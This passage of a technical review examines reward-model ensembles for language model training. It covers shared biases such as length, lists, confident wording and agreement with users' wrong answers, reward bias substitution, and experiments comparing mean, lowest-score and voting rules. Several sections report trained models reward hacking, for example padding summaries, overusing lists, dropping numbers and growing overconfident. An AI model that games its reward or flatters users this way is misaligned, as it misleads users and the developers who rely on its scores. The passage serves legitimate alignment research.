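Only FsfairX did much worse when the better answer was shorter. All three reward models did worse when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, although those pairs may simply have been harder.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided this problem by changing one feature at a time. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers then tested four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork data.

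On average, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs and more than half of the jargon pairs, and they chose the vague or technical version more often than people did. They disagreed on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people also liked the list version. A preference for lists is therefore not always an error, unlike the list bonus in the invented case. These averages do not show that every model had each bias.

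### Overconfidence and sycophancy

The evidence for a shared bias is stronger for confident wording. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers in four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models significantly preferred the one without the hedge, even though the hedge better reflected the answer's reliability. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

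All five models also favoured agreement with the user. For this test, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the model scored that answer highest:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
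| AllenAI, Llama | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, small Qwen | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, large Qwen | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, every value in the first column would be zero. Every model leans towards agreeing with the user, so averaging them could not cancel the bias. The size of the bias varies, so a developer could reduce it by choosing less biased models. The table does not show how often several models fail on the same question, which determines how many of these errors a majority vote would remove.

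Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that their reward models chose answers with a flattering tone about as often as people did. People chose them in about 50% of pairs, and language models acting as judges chose them in roughly 75% to 85%. Fein and colleagues tested agreement with a false answer, which is a clearer error than a flattering tone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that strong reward models and language-model judges remain highly susceptible to several biases.

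Some biases in the same experiments differed more between models. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option around in a list of choices, every reward model favoured some positions, but the DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last one, while the newer models favoured other positions. Averaging could partly cancel position biases like these.

### Common causes

Reward models share biases partly because annotators have similar habits. In 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Earlier research collected by Lamparth and colleagues found that annotators tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty and favour answers that match the user's beliefs, and that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. In two large data sets, a language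 model told to prefer longer answers reproduced about 57% of the human choices.

Training can amplify these biases. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models turned small imbalances in the training data into strong preferences.

A second cause is that developers reuse the same data. The Skywork collection combines several public data sets, and many leading open reward models were trained on it. Two reward models from different developers may therefore have been trained on the same annotators' choices. The answers in public preference data also often come from the same few families of language models. Fein and colleagues found that reward models scored answers partly by how typical they were of particular language models. The correlation averaged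 only about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value. They suggest that reward models learn to recognise styles common in their training data.

Related base models are a third cause. In an earlier analysis that Christian and colleagues cite, the choice between Llama and Gemma explained 27% of the variation in how differently ten reward models ranked words. Using several base models can reduce the resulting biases, but not the habits that every model learned from the same annotators. Those shared habits may help explain why Kohli found strongly correlated errors between judges from different families.

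### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often try to remove a known bias from a reward model before using it. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can cause training to exploit a different bias, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens in the response. They repeated each setting with four random seeds:

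| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model became more confident while getting more trivia questions wrong, and its stated confidence became less reliable as a predictor of whether it was right. None of this happened without the penalty. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confident wording caused the change.

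A simple model explains how it could. Suppose the reward is a × length + c × confidence, and both features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers, with averages of zero. Training with a KL penalty then moves the averages to

average length = (a × variance of length + c × covariance) / β,

average confidence = (c × variance of confidence + a × covariance) / β.

The covariance is negative if longer answers tend to contain more hedging. With both variances at 1, the covariance at −0.5, and c and β at 1, changing only the length coefficient gives:

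| Length coefficient a | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The reward for confidence never changes, yet confidence rises. A reward for length had been holding it down, because longer answers hedge more.

The covariance is a property of the language model, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which the same reward model and the same correction give identical results on any such test. After training, the correction succeeds with one starting model. With another, it improves quality but changes a second bias. With the third, it changes a second bias without improving quality, and with the fourth, it directly lowers quality. Developers have to examine answers from the trained language models,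 and measure other biases as well as the one they corrected, to tell which outcome occurred. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to distinguish the four outcomes.

The experiments used one reward model at a time, but the formula also applies to the mean score of an ensemble. If one model has a length coefficient of 1, another has −1, and both have a confidence coefficient of 1, the mean has a length coefficient of 0 and a confidence coefficient of 1. Training on the mean instead of the first model alone doubles the average confidence from 0.5 to 1. Cancelling opposing biases can therefore strengthen the effect of a shared one, just as a deliberate correction can.

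### Ensembles whose members are all corrected for length

Correcting every member for length in the same way can also turn opposing length biases into a shared one. Lamparth and colleagues applied one published method to all five reward models. It fits a curve that predicts a model's score from length across all prompts, and then subtracts the curve. They measured the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt, before and after the correction:

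| Reward model | Chat, before | Chat, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI, Llama | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork, large Qwen | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork, small Qwen | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

Before the correction, the four newer models had both positive and negative correlations between score and length on each task. Afterwards, all four correlations were negative for chat and positive for mathematics. Their average went from 0.06 to −0.13 for chat and from 0.01 to 0.12 for mathematics. An average of correlations is only a rough guide to how an ensemble would behave, but it suggests that the corrected models' mean score would depend more on length than the original models' mean score.

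With all chat prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But it can distort comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which are the only comparisons best-of-n makes. This is because some of the pooled correlation comes from differences between prompts, including the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and the correction subtracts that part too. After the correction, the AllenAI model's accuracy when choosing the best of 64 mathematics answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

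Shinoda and colleagues found that the same method could reverse a model's preference for style. They used a benchmark with an easy part, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and a hard part, where the wrong answer does. After the correction, FsfairX's score fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy part and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard part.

Fein and colleagues' correction, which does not have this effect, finds and removes the direction in a model's internal activations that separates padded from concise answers. On the chat prompts, it brought all five correlations closer to zero without changing their signs.

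Even perfect length corrections would leave the reward models' shared preference for confident wording, and the training experiment suggests that removing the reward for length can strengthen that preference. Removing it could also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing conflicts in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty could favour them. However, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the training experiment, perhaps because the model was already so sycophantic. Before training, it changed 65% of its correct answers to incorrect ones when a user questioned them.

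## Experiments that compare the rules

To learn how much the combination rule matters, researchers have to combine the same reward models in several ways and check the responses each rule selects, because measuring the biases of single models does not show this. Two groups did this in 2023 with models that are small by today's standards, and reached different conclusions about the lowest-score rule.

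### A simulated annotator with random mistakes

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. This model compared pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and its choices became the training labels. In one version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

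They then trained five proxy reward models on the same labels, starting from the same pretrained model. The five differed only in the starting parameters of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The main experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters, and other experiments used proxies with 7 million or 1.3 billion.

For best-of-n, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With correct labels, the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty all avoided overoptimization and raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single proxy. With flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but the mean-score rule now overoptimized. Its gold score peaked and then fell as n grew, while the gold scores for the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty did not fall.

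In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final gold score much lower. With flipped labels, the mean-score rule did best with a weight of 0.1.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during training. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean-score rule but only about 20% under the variance penalty. They take this as a sign that training on the mean exploits whichever model overrates a response. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a variance penalty should keep variance low whether or not it prevents exploitation.

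The results changed little with the settings. Ensembles of four and five did about equally well, and both usually beat ensembles of three. Most reasonable values of the penalty constant λ worked. The benefits also held with 35% of the labels flipped, and when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Picking one good proxy in advance would have been difficult, because the proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

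Coste and colleagues also calculated how often the gold model preferred each ensemble's responses to those from a single proxy. With 25% of the labels flipped, the win rates were:

| Use and size of the proxies | Mean score | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
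| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The lowest-score rule had a win rate of 58.3% with the 44-million-parameter proxies in best-of-n and 57.9% with the smallest proxies in reinforcement learning. The choice of rule mattered much more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. With the smallest proxies, training on the mean was hardly better than training on one model.

### Human labels and separate pretraining runs

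Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. In the third task, the reward models checked whether a news summary agreed with its source. Each ensemble combined five of the 25 T5 reward models described earlier. They tested reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

They tested the mean, the median, the lowest score, and the mean minus one standard deviation. A larger T5 reward model judged how often the chosen response beat one from the starting language model. The win rates for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, choosing among 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, were:

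| Rule | Summaries, small | Summaries, medium | Summaries, large | Assistant, small | Assistant, medium | Assistant, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 84.6% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 79.8% |
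| Lowest score | 72.7% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

Every rule beat the average single model in every column. The rules differed from one another by at most 2.4 percentage points. Taking the mean came first in five columns, and taking the lowest score came last in five. The exception was the smallest models on summaries, where both cautious rules beat the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem there.

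How the ensemble was built mattered more than how its scores were combined. With the largest models and the mean-score rule, ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed had a win rate on summaries 2.7 points lower than the ensembles in the table, whose members were pretrained separately. The best and worst rules in the same column differ by only 1.7 points. Separate pretraining is more expensive, because the developer has to pretrain several models from scratch.

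In reinforcement learning, no rule prevented overoptimization with the smallest reward models. The larger T5 model gave the trained assistants these average scores:

| Small reward models | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |
| Median | 1.66 | 1.17 |

All four scores fell when the KL penalty was weaker, and the score for the standard-deviation penalty fell more than those for the mean and the median. The order changed when the ensemble members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. At a KL weight of 0.025, the standard-deviation penalty then scored 0.24 and the mean 0.04. With the largest reward models, the ensembles' scores kept rising even at a KL weight of 0.01, the weakest tested, while the single model's score had begun to fall. These reinforcement-learning results do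 not include the lowest-score rule.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on this data. The ensembles also beat single models in this evaluation, but it revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling in some cases as training moved the language model further from its starting point.

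### Reward hacks that the ensembles did not stop

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the trained models' responses and found five habits that the ensembles did not prevent. One was the list bias described earlier. Lists made up about 8% of the preference data but about half of the trained assistant's answers.

Two more biases appeared in the Reddit summaries. The summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. People had only slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying in the preference data, but training made both dominant features of the output.

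The other two habits appeared in the news summaries, which became much shorter and mentioned fewer numbers. The reward models scored only factual accuracy on this task, and a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so every reward model rewarded them. Ensembles improved the results only slightly, and using different pretraining runs made little difference.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation for why the reward models fail to disagree. An ensemble can indicate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in its training data, but tends to be overconfident about responses far from that data. Training the language model moves it towards those distant responses, where the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

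These tests averaged the reward models' scores, so they do not show directly how using the lowest score would have worked. Using the lowest score would probably have made little difference to summary length, because training with any one of the five reward models also produced longer summaries. The effect on lists is less clear, because only three of the five reward models produced the 50% share on their own. If the other two gave lists little or no bonus, using the lowest score might have reduced the number of lists.

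### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' results on best-of-n disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues argue against the mean because its gold score falls at large n. But in their win rates for the 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean, the variance penalty and the lowest score were within 0.5 points of one another. The two measures may differ because a rule that occasionally picks a terrible response can have a much lower average score and still lose few comparisons.

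Coste and colleagues also searched many more responses. Choosing the best of 12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4, compared with 3.2 for the best of 64. A larger search finds more responses that one model badly overrates, so the mean may have failed only at search sizes that Eisenstein and colleagues did not test.

Label noise also affects how the rules compare. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the mean-score rule overoptimized only when they flipped labels. Their main proxies were also small, a fifth the size of the smallest T5 reward models. Small models trained on noisy labels make large individual errors, which cautious rules limit well. Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the cautious rules beat the mean only with the smallest models. But size can't fully explain the results, because the variance penalty also beat the mean with Coste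 and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter proxies.

The maximum-likelihood argument from voting theory supports the same conclusion. It favours the mean when errors are normally distributed and the lowest score when errors only raise scores. As a search gets longer, more of the top-scoring responses are overrated, so their errors move closer to the second case.

The studies also differ on how much ensembles help, largely because they define quality differently. Coste and colleagues define it as whatever the gold model rewards. If the gold model has an undeserved preference for lists and the proxies learn it, lists count as a real improvement and the experiment can't detect the shared bias. The flipped labels don't create a shared bias either, because they don't systematically favour any feature. Their conclusion that cautious rules practically eliminate overoptimization therefore applies to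 errors in copying the gold model, not to errors in the gold model's judgments.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models directly on human choices, which slightly favored features such as length. They also checked the responses themselves for problems that an automatic score can miss. But the difference between their T5 and PaLM 2 results shows that their evaluation was still not free of model bias.

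Finally, the two groups ran reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues recorded scores during training and stopped most runs after 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate language model for each KL weight until it had roughly converged. They point out that a score recorded partway through a run may be lower than the best score possible at that KL divergence, so curves from the two studies are hard to compare.

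### Five judges on school mathematics

Afrin and Shihab avoided evaluator bias by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Five judges scored the answers, and several rules then each picked one answer per problem. Afrin and Shihab used 200 problems for calibration and tuning and kept the other 120 for the final test.

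The table converts the reported accuracies into numbers of problems:

| Rule | Correct answers picked, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean score | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |

The cautious rules solved one more problem than the mean. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 1.7 points in the mean's favour to 4.2 points in the cautious rules' favour, so the test doesn't show which is better. Two other rules, which gave the judges unequal weights, solved 11 and 13 problems.

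The language model's weakness limited what any rule could achieve. Only 3% of its answers were correct, and it wrote no correct answer for 76 of the 120 test problems. The rules could differ only on the other 44, where the judges usually had to find one or two correct answers among 32. A stronger language model would make the test more sensitive but would not necessarily change the order of the rules.

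The benefit of using several judges was clearer. Afrin and Shihab compared the full ensemble with the average result from using a single judge. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also overstated the winner's quality by 0.107 less on the calibrated scale, with an interval from 0.080 to 0.139.

The mean also overstated the winner's quality less than every other rule except one, which weighted the judges by the covariance of their errors. Taking the lowest score led to more overstatement than taking the mean, even though the lowest score can never exceed the mean. This is possible because Afrin and Shihab first subtracted the typical score for each problem, which removes the general lowering that comes from taking the minimum. They then measured how far the winner's score exceeds the typical score by more than its quality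 justifies.

### Majority votes against average scores

None of the studies described here directly compares mean rank with mean score for several trained reward models under optimization. Choi and colleagues trained language models on ranks, but the ranks came from one reward model at a time. Three other studies from 2026 test votes or rankings in related settings.

In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. A rubric earned a higher reward if it helped judges give the better of two answers a higher score. Most experiments used one judge with 1.7 billion parameters. One experiment used five judges of 1 to 4 billion parameters from four model families and compared averaging their scores with taking a majority vote.

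The researchers then tested the finished rubrics on two benchmarks and used them to train a language model, which they tested on twelve tasks:

| Reward for the rubric writer | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five judges' scores | 37.9% | 29.4% | 67.3% |
| Majority vote of five judges | 42.7% | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| One judge | 46.0% | 44.4% | 69.3% |

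The majority vote produced rubrics that did better on both benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute averaging's low result to judges using the scale differently, a problem that rankings avoid. However, the vote's lead on RewardBench 2 came mostly from the category in which several answers are equally good, where voting scored 50.3% and averaging 30.0%. Averaging was slightly ahead in three of the other five categories.

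Another result in the same experiment casts doubt on that explanation. Li and colleagues also tried a reward that added a bonus for correct formatting to the average gap between the judges' scores, and it reached 46.2% on RewardBench 2, higher than the majority vote. With a single judge, adding the formatting bonus had raised accuracy from 37.2% to 46.0%, almost the same improvement. If plain averaging lacked the bonus, badly formatted rubrics could account for much of its low score.

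The order of the two rules also reversed in the trained language models, where averaging led by 1.1 points. Benchmark accuracy predicted training results poorly throughout the paper. A conventional reward model from Skywork scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above any of the rubrics, but the language model trained with it averaged 59.7% on the twelve tasks.

The comparison is also indirect, because the five judges influenced only how the model learned to write rubrics. A single judge applied the finished rubrics in the benchmark tests, so the table does not show whether five judges choose better answers by voting or by averaging.

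### Converting scores to wins

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested rankings more directly, but with many criteria and one judge instead of many reward models. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge's score is

log P(yes) − log P(no),

where "yes" means that the response meets the criterion. The criteria take the place of voters, and the true order of the responses depends on how many criteria each one really meets.

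One rule averages the raw scores. Another, called RLVR², uses only the order of the scores on each criterion. For each criterion, it records a win, tie or loss for every pair of responses and fits Bradley-Terry scores to these results. It then averages the fitted scores across criteria. Like the Borda count, it discards the size of the gaps between the original scores, although the new scores need not be evenly spaced. A third rule counts the criteria that the judge marks as met.

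Fan and colleagues measured how often each rule put a whole pool of responses in the correct order. They used two judges, Mistral with 7 billion parameters and Qwen with 27 billion, and two data sets, PointRubric and RubricHub-6:

| Rule | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average raw score | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
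| Wins, ties and losses | 66.0% | 13.8% | 84.7% | 38.8% |
| Number of criteria met | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Average clipped score | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Discarding the gaps hurt with Mistral on both data sets. With Qwen, it made almost no difference on PointRubric and helped slightly on RubricHub-6. Results were similar for picking the best response, which is all that best-of-n requires. On RubricHub-6, converting to wins lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 68.5% with Mistral and raised it from 91.0% to 91.3% with Qwen.

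One likely reason for the losses is that each criterion is really a yes-or-no question. If two responses both meet it, a small difference between their scores is mostly noise, but it still counts as a full win for one of them. The difference stays small in the raw scores. Counting the criteria met avoids these accidental wins, but it produces many ties, and a tie counts as a mistake when one response is better.

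Fan and colleagues also tested whether every criterion should have the same influence. Using the true answers, they rescaled the scores so that each criterion had the same average score gap between responses that met it and responses that did not. With Mistral, the share of pools in the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric and from 14.9% to 12.4% on RubricHub-6. Dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores, and standardizing can do the same.

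Fan and colleagues' own rule, which keeps moderate gaps and limits extreme ones, did best in all four columns. For each prompt, it sorts all the scores and splits them into a low group and a high group so that the scores lie as close as possible to their group's median. It then raises every score below the lower median to that median, lowers every score above the upper median to the upper median, and averages the results.

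This rule would not reliably protect an ensemble from one exploited reward model. In the invented pool of A, B, C and X, the best split puts model 1's score of 12 for X in a group of its own. The two limits are then 2 and 12, so the 12 is unchanged, and X wins with an average of 5.3 to A's 3.3. A single score that is extreme enough always forms its own group, and the upper limit rises with it.

Fan and colleagues also used some of the rules to train Mistral on writing tasks, with Qwen as the judge. On a writing test with a scale from 10 to 100, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on average raw scores, and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. These runs did not include the conversion to wins, so the study gives no evidence about rankings under optimization.

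### Four voting rules on simulated juries

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) compared only rules that use rankings. The voters were reward models, each fitted to one simulated person's comparisons of responses. Each simulated person weighted six moral values, including care, equality and authority, and Freedman chose typical weights for the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The reward models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs as the simulated people would.

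Juries of 30 then chose among responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Some juries came from one century and others from all three. Besides the Borda count and Copeland's rule, Freedman tested plurality, which picks the response with the most first-place rankings, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner.

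All four rules chose the same response in seven of the nine cases with a jury from one century, but in only one of the three with a mixed jury. When mixed juries considered gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant-runoff voting chose the response that the sixteenth-century juries favoured, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule chose the twentieth-century favourite. The twentieth-century group's moral weights lay mostly between those of the other two groups, so its favourites were natural compromises.

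Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups. But disagreement within a jury was not enough by itself to make the rules differ. The twentieth-century jurors' rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.08, yet all four rules agreed on all three questions. The rules differed in only two single-century cases, both from the twenty-first century, where the correlations were higher, at 0.49 and 0.40.

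Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because its result does not change when a near-copy of a response is added. The experiment did not include a mean-score rule or train a language model against the juries. It had no measure of which response was best, because the jurors represent people with different values. The results therefore show how often the rules disagree, but not which rule chooses better.

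## Weighting the models and checking them against outside evidence

Almost every rule compared so far treats the models alike, so swapping two models' scores would never change the winner. But a developer may know that one model is more accurate than the rest, or that two tend to make the same mistakes, and unequal weights can account for both.

### Weights from the covariance of the errors

Suppose two models score responses on a common scale, and their errors have variances s₁² and s₂² and covariance c. Model 1 gets weight w and model 2 gets 1 − w. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted score still contains the response's full quality. The variance of its error is

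w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)c.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error variance:

w = (s₂² − c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c).

Let model 1's error variance be 1 and model 2's be 4:

| Correlation of the errors | Weight of model 1 | Weight of model 2 | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
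| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Equal weights do worse than model 1 alone in every row. Model 2's best weight is negative when the correlation exceeds s₁/s₂, which is 0.5 here. At 0.8, model 2's error is largely a magnified copy of model 1's, so subtracting a third of model 2's score removes more error than it adds. For larger ensembles, Afrin and Shihab give the best weights as proportional to the row sums of the inverse of the error covariance matrix.

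Negative weights are risky when a language model trains on the combined score. If model 1 scores P above Q by 1 point and model 2 does so by 5, the weights in the last row still put P below Q by 0.33. Training would also reward low scores from model 2, much as whitening drove down the formatting reward in the earlier mathematics experiment.

The weights are also hard to estimate when the models are alike. The denominator of the formula is the variance of the difference between the two models' errors, which is close to zero for similar models, so a small mistake in the numerator changes the weight a lot. For example, if two models' errors each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the right weights are 0.5 and 0.5. But if a small sample puts the variances at 1.1 and 0.9 and the covariance at 0.95, the formula gives −0.5 and 1.5. With normal errors and 40 labelled responses, the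 standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.49, compared with 0.08 if the errors were independent.

The wrong weights do little harm here on ordinary responses, raising the error variance only from 0.975 to 1.075. The danger is that optimization can exploit the negative weight.

Developers can require weights of zero or more, and they can shrink the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern. Afrin and Shihab did both in their test on school mathematics. With the covariance weights, they got one more correct answer than with the plain mean, and the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality was 0.018 smaller. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.049 smaller to 0.009 larger, so the test does not show that the weights helped.

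Weighting cannot remove an error that every model makes to the same degree. All three models in the invented case score D at 5.5, so its weighted average is 5.5 for any weights that add up to 1.

### Weights from accuracy, confidence or spread

Accuracy is easier to estimate than a covariance matrix. When models vote between two responses and their errors are independent, maximum likelihood gives each model a weight of ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that it is right. A model with 90% accuracy then gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 70% gets 0.85, so the better model outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. The weights help much less when errors are correlated, and they barely helped with Kohli's nine judges.

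Accuracy weights can even do worse than equal ones. In 2025, developers combined two reward models that judge answers about images as well as text, one built on Qwen2.5-VL and the other on InternVL3. They set the weights from 1,000 validation comparisons, using either each model's accuracy or its confidence, which they measured by the average gap between its scores for the preferred and the rejected answer:

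| | Benchmarks with images | Text-only benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based model alone | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL-based model alone | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Accuracy weights | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Confidence weights | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Plain average | 82.6 | 80.7 |

Each model is better at one kind of task, so weights that suit one mix of comparisons can be wrong for another. Confidence weights, which are based on the gap between a model's scores, also add to the influence of a model with a large unit. That model already dominates the average because its gaps are large.

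Some weighting methods need no labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, used a single reward model that rates each response on ten safety rules. They measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero when every response gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy tended to agree less often with human choices, with a correlation of −0.84 on one data set and −0.96 on another. Their method therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to exp(−entropy/2), and it beat equal weights on the safety part of a reward-model benchmark.

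The pattern may not carry over to an ensemble of separate models. A broken model that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and would get the largest weight. Percentiles are evenly spread by construction, so a perfect model that reported percentiles would get the smallest weight. Li and colleagues also prove that if the weight of a "maximally entropic" rule starts near zero, training leaves it there. But their proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate correct responses above incorrect ones, which doesn't follow from an even spread of ratings.

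### Separating quality from a common cause

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to find shared errors in the scores themselves. They assume that each judge's score depends on both the response's quality and confounders, which are other hidden factors, such as length, that affect several judges at once.

CARE starts from a table of scores with one row per response and one column per judge. It computes the covariance matrix of the columns and inverts it. If the scores are jointly normal, a zero in the inverse means that two judges' scores are independent given the other judges' scores. CARE then splits the inverse into two parts, S − L. S is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and records direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model. L has low rank, so a few patterns generate all its entries, and each pattern shows how strongly one hidden factor affects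 each judge's scores. CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, assumes that the factor behind the strongest pattern is quality and weights the judges by that pattern.

This is consistent with the proof that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because CARE adds assumptions, including that quality causes the strongest shared variation. Suppose half of the responses in a data set are lists, each with the undeserved bonus of 4.5, and true quality has a variance of 1. The bonus then has a variance of 5.1, so if the judges differ enough for CARE to find two patterns, it will label the list bonus as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the right pattern when this might happen.

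CARE's guarantee for continuous scores also requires the patterns to be orthogonal, meaning that multiplying two patterns judge by judge and adding up the products must give zero. If every judge responds positively to quality, a confounder can meet this condition only by raising some judges' scores and lowering others'. If the judges also have equal, independent noise and equal sensitivity to quality, the confounder's effects must add up to zero, so the plain mean would already cancel them. The guarantee allows small departures from orthogonality, but a bias that pushes every judge the same way can be a large departure. In the invented case, quality and the list bonus produce exactly the same pattern, so CARE would find one factor instead of two.

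A second version, CARE-Tensor, treats quality and the confounder as yes-or-no variables. It sorts the judges into three groups whose scores must be independent of each other once quality and the confounder are fixed. Many different sets of hidden factors fit the covariances between pairs of judges equally well, but the average products of scores from all three groups can identify a single set. CARE-Tensor uses these products to estimate the judges' average scores for each of the four combinations of quality and confounder, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a response is good.

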